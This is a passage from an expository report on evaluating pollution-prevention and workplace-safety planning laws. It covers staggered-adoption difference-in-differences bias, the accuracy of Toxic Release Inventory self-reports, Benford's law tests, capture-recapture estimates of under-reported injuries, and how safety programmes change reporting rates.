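Researchers like to compare early adopters with states that adopt later, because later adopters are often more similar to them than states that never adopt are. However, firms in the later states may be preparing for their own state's law. If releases in the late state had fallen to 95 in year 2 because its bill was already before the legislature, the early state's first-year effect would have appeared to be −5.

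Baker and colleagues advise researchers to decide which effect they want to estimate, make each two-group comparison separately, and only then average the results. They think the older practice has "almost certainly yielded misleading results" in several cases. Their approach gives valid margins of error only when the effective sample is large. A study of planning laws may have a small effective sample even with thousands of plants, because perhaps only a dozen or so states changed their law, and plants in the same state share a legislature, inspectors and economy.

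### What the years before the law can show

When the data are noisy, a test of whether the groups moved in parallel before the law can easily miss a real difference. Suppose releases in the adopting states were already falling by 2 units a year more than elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to the law, and the standard error on any comparison of two years is also 2. A 5% test based on one year-to-year change would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. If the drift continued, then five years after the baseline it would make the law appear to have reduced releases by 10 units more than it did.

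Over a longer history of four years, the gap grows to 8 units, and the test would detect it about 98% of the time. Evaluators therefore benefit from data that begin well before anyone proposed the law.

Baker and colleagues use Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for low-income people, to illustrate the problem. They compare deaths among adults aged 20 to 64 in 978 counties in states that expanded the programme in 2014 with deaths in 1,222 counties in states that had not by 2019. In the first year, the expansion appeared to prevent 2.6 deaths per 100,000 adults. None of the differences before 2014 was statistically significant, which many researchers would take as a sign that the comparison was sound. But those differences averaged about 2.3 deaths, larger than all but one of the estimated effects after the expansion.

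They then apply Rambachan and Roth's limits on departures from parallel trends. The largest one-year divergence before 2014 was about 4 deaths. If the divergence in 2014 was no larger, the effect lay between −6.6 and +1.4, and allowing for sampling error widens the range to −11.1 to +5.1. Passing the test had obscured that the data were too imprecise to determine whether the effect was positive or negative.

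Jonathan Roth has pointed out that publishing only the studies that pass a test for trends before the law can make the bias worse. If releases are already drifting down, they will look flat when the last year before the law happens to be unusually high. Researchers measure the law's effect from that same year, so the fall afterwards looks larger than it would have in a typical study.

A failed pre-trend test is also hard to interpret. If releases in the adopting states begin to fall two years before the law, firms may be preparing for it or responding to voter pressure that would have come anyway. If they are preparing for the law, the early fall is part of its effect, and the researcher should use an earlier baseline. If they are responding to voter pressure, the early fall biases the estimate, and an earlier baseline would make the bias worse.

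Augustin and colleagues try to separate anticipation from pre-existing differences in trends. They first check whether groups still waiting to adopt move in parallel with groups that never adopt. If so, they look for a change among groups about to adopt. In the Indonesian data they found signs of anticipation, but they also found some divergence in at least one group of schools just before the anticipation began, so the test did not completely settle the matter.

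### Bui and Kapon's 6,486 facilities

Bui and Kapon used differences in adoption dates to estimate the effect of state pollution prevention programmes. They followed 6,486 manufacturing facilities that reported to the TRI in every year from 1988 to 2003, and counted only chemicals whose reporting rules had not changed. The programmes include toxics use reduction acts like the one in Massachusetts, as well as technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. Bui and Kapon did not separately estimate the effect of a duty to plan.

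Their two-way fixed effects regression models the logarithm of each facility's releases and controls for federal grants, state government spending and information from programmes in other states. They found that a state programme reduced releases by 11% overall, and by about 18% for chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act did not regulate. These figures read the regression coefficients directly as percentages; the exact conversions from logarithms are 10% and 16%. When they separated the types of programme, only technical assistance significantly reduced releases of the chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, by about 20%. That result supports free technical assistance more than compulsory planning.

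In states that adopted before 1990, the estimated falls were 28% for all releases and 23% for the chemicals outside the Clean Air Act. In states that adopted after 1990, both estimated falls were about 9%, and neither was statistically significant. For all releases, the 95% confidence interval in the late states runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 28%. This range includes the 28% fall estimated for the early states, so the results don't show that late programmes did nothing.

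Bui and Kapon make two arguments that the adoption dates were exogenous, meaning unrelated to other influences on releases. One is that the EPA did not publish the 1988 TRI figures until October 1990, when 27 states already had a programme, so those legislatures could hardly have been reacting to the figures. This argument is less convincing for the 21 states that adopted between then and May 1991. Legislators could also have learned about local pollution from newspapers or their own agencies.

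The other argument relies on a Hausman test, which checks whether the estimate changes when the researcher uses an instrument. The instrument here was the ratio of a state's debt to its revenue, and the test gave no sign that adoption depended on pollution. But a recession can raise a state's debt ratio and reduce factory output at the same time, and controlling for government spending may not remove that connection.

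The larger difficulty is that the TRI data start too late. The number of facilities in each group, and how much history each one has, follow from the paper's own counts:

| State adopted its programme | Facilities | Years of data before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By 1988 | 2,234 | 0 |
| In 1989 | 1,692 | 1 |
| In 1990 | 1,460 | 2 |
| After 1990 | 1,100 | 3.3 on average |

About 61% of the facilities were in states that had adopted by 1989. More than half of those have no data from before adoption, and the rest have only 1988. Nobody can check earlier trends for any of them, because that takes at least two years of pre-adoption data. If firms in the 1989 group started acting while their legislatures were still debating, even their single baseline year is contaminated.

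The comparison group of facilities in states that had not yet adopted a programme shrank quickly, from 2,560 in 1989 to 1,100 in 1990. By May 1991, 48 states had a programme, and only Nebraska adopted one after 1992, in 1997. Although the data run for 16 years, a researcher using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would have a substantial comparison group for only the first two years of the 1989 programmes and the first year of the 1990 ones. Bennear's study had the advantage that most states never passed a planning law in that period.

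If a programme counts from its year of adoption, the 28% estimate for the early states comes entirely from a forbidden comparison. The only facilities in that regression whose status changes are the 1,692 in states that adopted in 1989, and the regression compares them only with facilities in states that already had a programme. The estimate for the late states has a different problem. Nearly all of these states adopted in 1991, so the regression can barely distinguish the effect of their programmes from whatever else happened that year, which helps to explain the wide confidence interval.

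Forbidden comparisons don't bias the estimates if the programmes' effects were constant over time, but some of Bui and Kapon's other results suggest they weren't. State grants were at first associated with higher total releases, but then reduced releases by about 3% for each year the grants had been available, so the net effect was a reduction after four years. Effects that grow like this would make the programmes look weaker than they were, while effects that fade would make them look stronger, because releases in the comparison states would be rising back towards their old level.

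Bui's earlier draft, which covered 7,157 facilities, found a similar pattern, with releases falling 24% in early-adopting states and 5% in late ones. It also estimated that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 reduced releases by 65–76%. That Act applied to every state at once, so any other national change around 1990 could have contributed to the figure. The later paper instead used the federal grants each state received, and linked each extra $100,000 to a fall of 1–1.5%. Results can also depend heavily on which start date is used. Among the 11 states with numerical targets for reducing pollution, the early adopters' releases outside the Clean Air Act fell by more than half between adoption and the deadline for meeting the target, but were not significantly lower after the deadline. This result comes from only three states.

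Bui and Kapon also tried to rule out a spurious result by giving each programme a false adoption date. Ideally, the false dates would fall before any programme began, but the data don't go back that far. Bui and Kapon instead moved every adoption date one year earlier, estimated the effect again and found nothing significant. They got the same result with dates two, three and four years early, and took this as convincing evidence that their main finding was real.

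A real and lasting effect should still mostly show up when the test uses a false, earlier adoption date. Suppose a state adopted its programme in 1991 and the researcher moves the date to 1990. The programme was in place for 13 of the 14 years now counted as "after", so an 11% reduction, measured against a state that never adopts, should still appear as about 10%. The actual false-date estimate was a rise of about 1.5%, and its confidence interval narrowly excludes a 10% fall.

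The likely reason is that the false dates remove much of the information. Moving the 1989 programmes to 1988 makes those 1,692 facilities appear to have had a programme in every year, so they no longer have a "before" period. Moving the dates by three years does the same to 48 states, leaving at most two whose status changes. A null result would therefore be unsurprising whether or not the programmes worked.

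A better test would use only the years before each state's real adoption date and check whether a false adoption date within them appears to have an effect. The 1,100 facilities in late-adopting states have about three such years of data, enough for a rough check. The test is impossible for early-adopting states, where the reported effect is largest, because the TRI began too late.

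## How accurate are the numbers that firms report about themselves?

Firms' own figures are often very incomplete. American employers seem to leave between a quarter and two-thirds of serious injuries out of the government's main survey, depending on the state and the method of counting. In Massachusetts, up to 40% of the recorded fall in toxic releases may have come from plants that no longer had to report a chemical but were still using it. A constant reporting rate doesn't affect the percentage change in the reported figures, so an evaluator needs to know whether the rate changes as well as how low it is.

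### Where the TRI figures come from

Bennear, Ramirez Harrington, and Bui and Kapon all took their pollution figures from the TRI. Each covered facility reports once a year how many pounds of each listed chemical it released into the air, water and land, how much it sent elsewhere as waste, and what it did to prevent pollution. The law does not require facilities to measure their releases. A facility without measurements can make a reasonable estimate, for instance by assuming that a fixed share of the solvent it buys evaporates.

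If a plan leads the plant to buy 10% less solvent, an estimate like that falls by 10%. If the plan leads workers to keep the lids on the tanks, actual releases fall, but the estimate stays the same until an engineer revises the assumed share. Reported releases also fall if the engineer lowers the share when nothing has changed at the plant.

According to EPA's *TRI Connections*, the agency checks facilities' reports in two rounds. In summer it contacts facilities with the largest releases or unusually large changes. In spring it looks for facilities that reported identical amounts several years in a row, or that hold a lot of a volatile chemical but report little or no release to the air. It also compares the reports with other records, such as water discharge reports and shipping documents for hazardous waste. In the 2023 data the agency found almost 2,000 potential errors, about 40% of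 them through these comparisons, and facilities sent in about 1,000 revised or late reports.

These checks should be good at finding forgotten forms and misplaced decimal points. They are less likely to catch a plant that reports half its true releases every year, because nothing about its figures looks odd. EPA also compares the TRI with a national inventory of air emissions, but that inventory takes some of its data from the facilities themselves, so the same mistake can appear in both.

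### Monitors and first digits

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compares the air emissions that plants reported to the TRI with the chemical concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Firms reported large drops in emissions, but measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount. A mismatch at one monitor proves little, because the monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and wind may blow a plant's emissions away from it. But if reported emissions regularly fall faster than measured concentrations, the TRI probably overstates the improvement.

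De Marchi and Hamilton also tested the reported numbers for signs of inaccuracy, using a regularity called Benford's law. In many large collections of numbers, the share that begins with the digit *d* is close to

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

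The law works best for numbers that vary enormously in size, as toxic releases do. A release has to double to get from 100 pounds to 200, but it has to grow only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. So if releases grow and shrink by percentages, far more of them will begin with 1 than with 9 at any given time.

De Marchi and Hamilton expected a chemical's reported emissions to follow this kind of declining pattern if its monitored concentrations did. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid did not, so de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals, both of which are heavily regulated.

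Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested the total releases of 7,684 facilities in areas where the government had declared flood disasters. On average, the share of each first digit differed from Benford's law by about a third of a percentage point, and the second digits also fitted well. They took this as a sign that the data contain no widespread errors or manipulation, but cautioned that it doesn't confirm any individual figure.

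Both results could be right, because Osiecki and colleagues added together all the chemicals at each facility, and inaccurate figures for lead or nitric acid could easily go unnoticed in the total. An evaluator who cares about one chemical needs a test of the figures reported for that chemical.

A digit test can reveal that people are guessing. If many managers write down 500 pounds when they don't know the answer, too many figures will begin with 5. But the test can't distinguish honest guesses from dishonest ones, or show whether the true figures are higher or lower.

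A Benford's law test also can't detect under-reporting by a constant proportion. Suppose the true releases follow Benford's law and every plant reports exactly half of them. The reported figures that begin with 1 are then the ones whose true values begin with 2 or 3. Those make up 17.6% and 12.5% of the true values, or 30.1% in total, which is the share Benford's law predicts for 1. The other digits also keep their predicted shares, and the same is true for any other proportion. A set of reports can therefore pass the test perfectly when plants report only 50% of their releases, or when that rate falls from 90% to 50% in the year a planning law takes effect.

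Firms' reports can also become more or less accurate when the rules change. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to study lead reports before and after a 2001 EPA rule, and found that accuracy improved significantly. The improvement puzzled them because the rule required firms to do more about lead, while the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest it happened because firms had invested in new systems to comply and the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead.

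Some of the improvement may have come from a change in which facilities had to report. In 2001 EPA also began to require reports from facilities that handled as little as 100 pounds of lead, according to Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*. Adding many small facilities spreads the figures over a wider range, which can bring them closer to Benford's law even if nobody reports more carefully. Comparing the same facilities before and after the rule would remove this effect. If those facilities did report more accurately, a study of the rule's effect on lead releases would have to separate the change in releases from the change in reporting.

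### Chemicals that drop out of the register

For most chemicals, a facility has to report to the TRI only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. A plant that cleans its parts with 10,100 pounds of a solvent a year must report all its releases of that solvent, but it could stop reporting them if it cut its use to 9,900 pounds. When a chemical disappears from a plant's reports, the plant may have closed, stopped using the chemical, or fallen just below the threshold.

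Massachusetts collects enough extra information to distinguish some of these cases. Under TURA, facilities report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The form has an optional question asking why a facility has stopped reporting a chemical. According to Stavins and Miller, about a third of the facilities that stopped reporting a chemical answered the question. Among those that did, facilities close to the threshold were more likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical. The researchers used this pattern to predict the reason for the facilities that hadn't answered.

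They still had to guess how much these facilities went on releasing. Stavins and Miller illustrate the problem with an imaginary facility that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first, and drops below the threshold for the second. Its total for 1993 depends on what the researcher assumes about the second chemical:

| Assumption | Second chemical | Total in 1993 | Fall from 1,000 pounds |
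|---|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped | 0 | 495 | 50.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all facilities | 475 | 970 | 3% |
| Releases stayed at the last reported level | 500 | 995 | 0.5% |

Stavins and Miller note that government agencies and academics were making the first assumption whenever they added up the reported figures. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a facility that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it.

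Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, applied these methods to the Massachusetts data and found that non-reporting below the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in the state's toxic releases. If that share applied to the 87% fall that Massachusetts reported for TURA's first decade, the true fall would be about 52%, which is still a large improvement.

Bennear also found that ranking facilities by their reported releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the list up to 45% of the time. A researcher who matches plants on reported releases may therefore pair a clean plant with one that has merely stopped reporting.

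A planning law can make the threshold problem worse because it encourages plants to use less. Imagine 100 plants under such a law, each releasing 500 pounds a year of a cleaning solvent. Twenty of them use only slightly more than the threshold. The law leads every plant to use and release 5% less, and those 20 stop reporting. True releases fall from 50,000 pounds to 47,500, but recorded releases fall to 38,000. If nothing changes at plants elsewhere, a difference-in-differences estimate will show a 24% reduction instead of the true 5%. The number of chemicals that each plant reports, one of the outcomes in Bennear's earlier study of 14 states, is even more exposed to this error.

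Reporting thresholds can distort the comparison even if they account for the same share of the recorded fall at all plants. The 30% effect in Bennear's earlier study could mean that releases ended up 30% lower at regulated plants than at unregulated ones. In that case, if releases fell from 100 pounds to 60 at unregulated plants, they fell from 100 to 42 at regulated ones. If non-reporting explains 40% of both falls, true releases fell to 76 and about 65 pounds, and the law's effect was about 14%. The 30% could instead mean that the fall was 30% larger at regulated plants, which would still be true after the correction because both falls shrink in proportion. The real correction is probably smaller, since 40% is the top of Bennear's range for Massachusetts. Thresholds alone are therefore unlikely to account for all of her result, but they could make the law look substantially more effective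 than it was.

### Counting injuries from two incomplete lists

The main American source on workplace safety is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers answer it from the injury log that OSHA's rules require. According to Safety+Health's *BLS says nonfatal injuries and illnesses decreased in 2024*, private employers reported an estimated 2.5 million cases in 2024, 3.1% fewer than in 2023. A drop in the reporting rate from 60% to about 58% would have produced the same decrease even if the true number of cases had not changed.

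To estimate the survey's reporting rate, researchers compare the injuries it lists with workers' compensation claims. They use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose the survey lists 60 injuries, the compensation system lists 80, and 48 appear on both lists. The survey includes 48 of the 80 injuries on the compensation list, or 60%. If it includes the same share of all injuries, its 60 cases are 60% of the total, so the total is 100.

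In general, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and *m* cases appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 80}{48} = 100$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula. In the example, 92 different injuries appear on at least one list, so the formula implies that 8 appear on neither.

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied the method to six states, using injuries that kept people off work longer than the compensation waiting period. In West Virginia, the survey data represented 37,191 injuries and the compensation data 45,645, with 34,048 in both. The formula gives a total of 49,858 injuries, of which the survey captured 75% and the compensation system 92%.

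Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, had already used the same approach in Michigan, and Boden, in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, later did so in California. All three studies found that the survey missed many injuries:

| Place and years | Share of injuries in the survey | Share in workers' compensation |
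|---|---|---|
| Six states, 1998–2001 | 51–76% | 65–93% |
| Michigan, 1999–2001 | 32% | 66% |
| California, 2007–08 | 42–49% | about 77% |

The figures for the six states are adjusted for differences between kinds of workers, injuries and employers, but the adjustment changed the results little. Across those states, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries, and about 69,000 appeared on neither list. The differences between the states surprised Boden and Ozonoff because the survey uses the same rules nationwide.

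Rosenman and colleagues estimated that Michigan had 869,034 work-related injuries and illnesses a year, compared with the official figure of 281,567. They matched individual cases only when the worker had lost more than seven days, and found that the official survey had included 32.4% of them. They then divided the official total for all injuries and illnesses by 0.324. The result is right only if employers leave out minor injuries at the same rate as serious ones, and the matched cases can't show whether they do.

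Boden's estimates for California vary mainly because the two lists are hard to match. Some workers receive compensation for a permanent disability but have no record of payments for time off work, so it is unclear whether the survey should have included them. Leaving them out raises the estimated share of cases that the survey captured by about 5 percentage points. The paper's conclusion gives the share missed as about 40% to 50%, but its estimates range from 51% to 58%.

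### When both lists miss the same injuries

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an injury on one list is no more likely than other injuries to appear on the second. This assumption is probably false. In some firms the same person fills in the survey and handles compensation claims. If a worker tells nobody about an injury, it will rarely reach either list.

In the earlier example, compensation recorded 48 of the 60 injuries that the survey caught and missed 12, so the odds of its recording an injury were 4 to 1. Among the 40 that the survey missed, compensation recorded 32 and missed 8, which is also 4 to 1. The figure of 8 comes from the formula, which is based on the assumption that these odds are equal.

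Now suppose that 24 injuries were on neither list. The total rises to 116 and the survey's reporting rate falls from 60% to 52%. Among injuries the survey missed, the odds of compensation recording one are 32 to 24, a third of the odds among injuries it caught. Statisticians call this an odds ratio of 3. With an odds ratio of 5, 40 injuries are on neither list and the rate is 45%. The researcher sees the same three numbers, 60, 80 and 48, in every case, and can't tell which total is right without further information.

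Boden applied the same calculation to the California data. The survey's share fell to between 33% and 40% with an odds ratio of 3, and to about a third with an odds ratio of 5. Compensation's share fell further, from about 77% to roughly half with an odds ratio of 5.

Mistakes in matching have the opposite effect. If the two lists spell a worker's name differently and the researcher fails to match the two records, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. In California this probably made little difference. When Boden increased the number of matched cases by 10%, the survey's estimated share rose by less than 2 percentage points.

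### How large is the undercount?

BLS accepts that its survey misses cases but doubts that anyone can say confidently how many. Its 2014 review, *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, notes that estimates of the undercount ranged from 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method, and that other research had found only a small undercount. Workers' compensation also covers some injuries that the survey isn't meant to count. For example, some states compensate a worker who is hurt while making lunch, but OSHA's rules, which the survey follows, exclude that injury. Treating such cases as missed makes the survey look less complete than it is.

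Gunter (2016), in *An update on SOII undercount research activities*, describes a study in which Washington State researchers asked 103 workplaces why 171 compensation claims were missing from the survey. About 45% were missing because the employer's injury log was wrong, and 15% because the employer had filled in the survey incorrectly. Another 35% were missing because of differences between the compensation system and the survey, including injuries that OSHA's rules did not require the employer to record. The workplaces were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that a sizeable part of the apparent undercount may not be under-reporting.

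Better matching of compensation claims to the survey also lowers the estimated undercount. A company with ten sites may receive the survey at only one of them, and most compensation records don't show where in the company the injury happened. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers’ Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey*, used Washington's unemployment insurance records to identify the claims that the survey should have included, and found 70% of those claims in it. Boden and Ozonoff had estimated that the survey captured 55% of injuries in the same state. Wuellner and colleagues attribute most of the difference to method, though OSHA had also changed its record-keeping rules in between.

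The share of claims that employers reported averaged 70%, ranging from 48% for information and financial firms to 84% for state government. Workplaces with at least 1,000 employees reported 86% of claims, while those with 11 to 49 reported 61%. A planning law that covers only large plants would therefore apply to the employers with the most complete records, and their injury rates would look too high compared with those of small plants.

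In the same study, the compensation system had recorded 96% of the injuries in the survey. If the two sources record injuries independently, the system catches nearly every serious injury in Washington. The most recent work, *Sociodemographic, Industry and Health Factors Associated With Underutilization of Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Wuellner and Bonauto, October 2025), casts doubt on that. It used telephone interviews with more than 31,000 Washington workers from 2017 to 2022. Of those who had needed treatment for a work-related injury or illness in the past year, only 51.3% had used workers' compensation.

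The two figures don't cover quite the same injuries, because the interviews included people who saw a doctor but missed no work, and who may have had less reason to make a claim. Even so, one would expect a gap like that between 96% and 51% if many workers never tell their employers they are hurt. Two lists that both depend on employers and claims can agree closely and still both miss these workers.

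### Which errors bias a study of a planning law?

The invented figures below show how reporting errors that are constant, follow a trend or are related to the law affect an estimate of the law's percentage effect. Regulated and unregulated plants each have 1,000 injuries a year before the law. The law reduces injuries at regulated plants to 800, a fall of 20%, and injuries at unregulated plants stay the same. The estimate is the ratio of recorded injuries after the law to those before it at regulated plants, divided by the same ratio at unregulated plants.

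| Type of error | Reporting rate, regulated plants | Reporting rate, other plants | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% throughout | 50% throughout | −20% |
| Trending, same in both groups | 60% to 54% | 50% to 45% | −20% |
| Trending, regulated plants only | 60% to 54% | 50% throughout | −28% |
| Law-related | 60% to 75% | 50% throughout | 0% |

The differences between states in the capture-recapture studies matter less if an evaluator compares percentage changes instead of injury counts, because a constant reporting rate cancels out. It is harder to show that the rate is constant. Wuellner and Bonauto found little change in Washington over 20 years, with 52% of injured workers using compensation in 2002 and 61% in 2007. But their yearly estimates are imprecise, ranging from 44.5% in 2019 to 59.7% in 2017. Reporting could have changed by several percentage points without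 showing up in the interviews, and a change of that size could hide or imitate a modest effect of a law.

Gunter reports that under-reporting to the federal survey rose slightly in Washington between 2002 and 2011. This does not bias a comparison between states if reporting fell by the same proportion everywhere, as in the second row. But reporting trends may differ because industries change in different ways. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found that under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in insecure jobs than among those in standard jobs. If regulated plants replaced permanent staff with temporary workers faster than other plants did, their recorded injuries could fall for that reason alone. Several years of data from before the law may reveal such a trend.

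Data from before a law can't be used to detect a reporting error that the law causes, because the reporting rate changes only when the law takes effect. Boden and Ozonoff cite a finding that laws making it harder to claim workers' compensation reduced the number of injuries with days off work recorded in the federal survey by 10%, although the survey has its own recording rules. One likely reason is that many employers wrongly use their state's compensation rules to decide what to record. Dave Bonauto, one of the Washington researchers, told The Spokesman-Review that under-reporting may also depend on how well a state enforces OSHA's record-keeping rules. If a state steps up that enforcement when it passes a planning law, recorded injuries may rise even as the true number falls.

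A planning law can also introduce error by pushing plants below the reporting threshold, which makes the law look better than it is. Changing the threshold for everyone would not solve this, because some plants will always be just above it. Recording how much of a chemical each plant uses, as Massachusetts does, at least lets researchers estimate the size of the error.

The most direct check on a law-related error is a measurement that the regulated firm doesn't produce. EPA's air monitors provide one for some chemicals. In 2017–18, BLS tested a household survey that asked workers about injuries. According to BLS's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*, the first results showed that workers can supply injury data, but with less detail and accuracy than employers. These answers could still be useful to an evaluator, as long as a planning law doesn't change how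 workers answer.

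## Can a safety programme make the record look worse while making work safer?

Yes, because a programme can change the share of injuries that people report as well as the number that occur. Training, incident logs and no-blame rules encourage people to report injuries they would once have ignored. Penalties and fear of inspection discourage reporting, and a bonus for an injury-free month may do the same, so a programme that prevents nothing can make the record look better. A change in the reporting rate caused by the law or safety programme itself is called reporting reactivity.

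The invented figures below show a year's injuries at one large firm before and after three different programmes.

| Programme | True injuries | Reporting rate | Recorded injuries | Change in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and encourages reporting | 1,000 to 800 | 50% to 70% | 500 to 560 | +12% |
| Does nothing, and discourages reporting | 1,000 to 1,000 | 50% to 40% | 500 to 400 | −20% |
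| Does harm, and discourages reporting | 1,000 to 1,100 | 50% to 35% | 500 to 385 | −23% |

The best programme has the worst record, and the third has the best record even though injuries rose under it. Perhaps people stopped mentioning broken machine guards, so nobody repaired them.

If a programme cuts true injuries by a share *s*, the record gets worse whenever

$$\frac{\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}} > \frac{1}{1-s}$$

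If true injuries fall by 20%, recorded injuries will still rise if the reporting rate grows by a factor of more than 1.25, for example from 50% to anything above 62.5%. A firm that already reports 90% of its injuries can raise its rate by a factor of at most 1.11, which could not hide a true fall of more than 10%. Better reporting can therefore mislead an evaluator more at firms that used to report a smaller share of their injuries.

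People can start reporting within weeks, while plans take years to carry out. Suppose the first programme raises the reporting rate to 70% at once, but true injuries fall only to 950 in the first year and reach 800 later. Recorded injuries rise from 500 to 665, then fall to 560. An evaluator who stopped after a year would find a 33% increase. Comparing the first year with later years gives the correct 16% fall for that period if the reporting rate has settled, but leaves out the improvement in the first year.

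### Hospitals that find more mistakes

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that hospital units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching tended to have more detected drug errors. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. The rank correlation between coaching ratings and detected errors was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

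Edmondson attributed this to staff in the better-led units being more willing to report errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes and got a similar order, with one clear exception. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error did not follow the pattern, which is some evidence that the better-led units did not simply have sicker patients.

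Eight units is a very small sample, though. A 95% confidence interval around the 0.31 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the two correlations may not differ. The study also can't show that the open units made fewer actual errors; Edmondson only speculates that they did.

The differences appeared between units of the same hospital. Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that they had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. A planning mandate could likewise raise reporting in one department of a plant but not in another, depending on who runs them.

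Even when everyone is willing to report, some places will record more events because people there look harder for them. The reporting rate is the share of events that people detect multiplied by the share of detected events that they record. Medical researchers use the term "surveillance bias" for distortions that arise because some clinicians look for a condition more often than others.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues studied blood clots after major surgery, using insurance claims for 954,926 patients at 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned patients least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals that scored higher on size, accreditations and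 quality schemes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than low-scoring ones (95.5% against 93.3%) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8).

Doctors also order scans because they suspect a clot, so hospitals with more real clots will scan more. Ju, Chung and colleagues repeated the analysis with clinical records and detailed adjustments for patients' risk in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014). Scanning was still the main influence on recorded clots, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with them. This makes sicker patients a less likely reason for the higher counts, but the study cannot fully rule out that some hospitals scanned more because more of their patients had clots.

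Planning mandates create the same difficulty when they require more inspections. A refinery that starts checking its pipes twice as often will probably find more cracks, even if the pipes are in better condition than before.

### Discipline, bonuses and fear of inspection

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2011 survey of 1,020 apprentices in the Midwest about the sites where they worked. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said that workers reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere.

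On sites that offered individuals cash or prizes for avoiding injury, 56% of apprentices said workers usually reported injuries, compared with 45% on other sites, although rewards were expected to discourage reporting. This does not prove that bonuses are harmless, because employers that offered rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety and may have been better organised in other ways. One apprentice described how crews reasoned: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." The evidence against discipline is stronger, although it comes from only about 70 apprentices' impressions of what co-workers did.

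What workers think of their employer's approach to safety, known as the safety climate, also seems to affect reporting. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites research by Probst and colleagues as finding that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate and 47% at those with a good one. If a firm moved from the first group to the second and its reporting changed to match, its reporting rate would rise from 19% to 53%. True injuries would then have to fall by 64% just to keep the recorded number the same. But the research compared different firms, so it cannot show that any one firm would change that much.

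Most of the evidence on climate and reporting comes from surveys taken at a single time. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. That trial involved 390 unionised janitors, and the review lists safety training as a factor that made workers more likely to claim compensation for an injury. By contrast, a study of veterans' hospitals found less reporting where management made workers' safety a priority, but the review rated that study's quality as low.

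*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) summarises earlier research that generally links supportive safety climates to fewer injuries. If a good climate also encourages reporting, studies that rely on company records will understate its benefit. However, Beus points out that many studies compared workers' opinions with injuries that had already happened, so the injuries may have lowered workers' opinions of the firm.

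Regulators can change the record too. In late 1981, federal and some state inspectors began using plants' injury records to decide which ones to inspect. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* compares changes in reported injuries across states and industries with and without this procedure, using 3,059 plants that inspectors had not visited. Reported injury rates fell 5–14% at plants potentially subject to the procedure. Some of these plants may have become safer to avoid an inspection, but hiding injuries was a cheaper way to avoid one. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that inaccurate records let employers with hazardous workplaces avoid inspections or receive incomplete ones.

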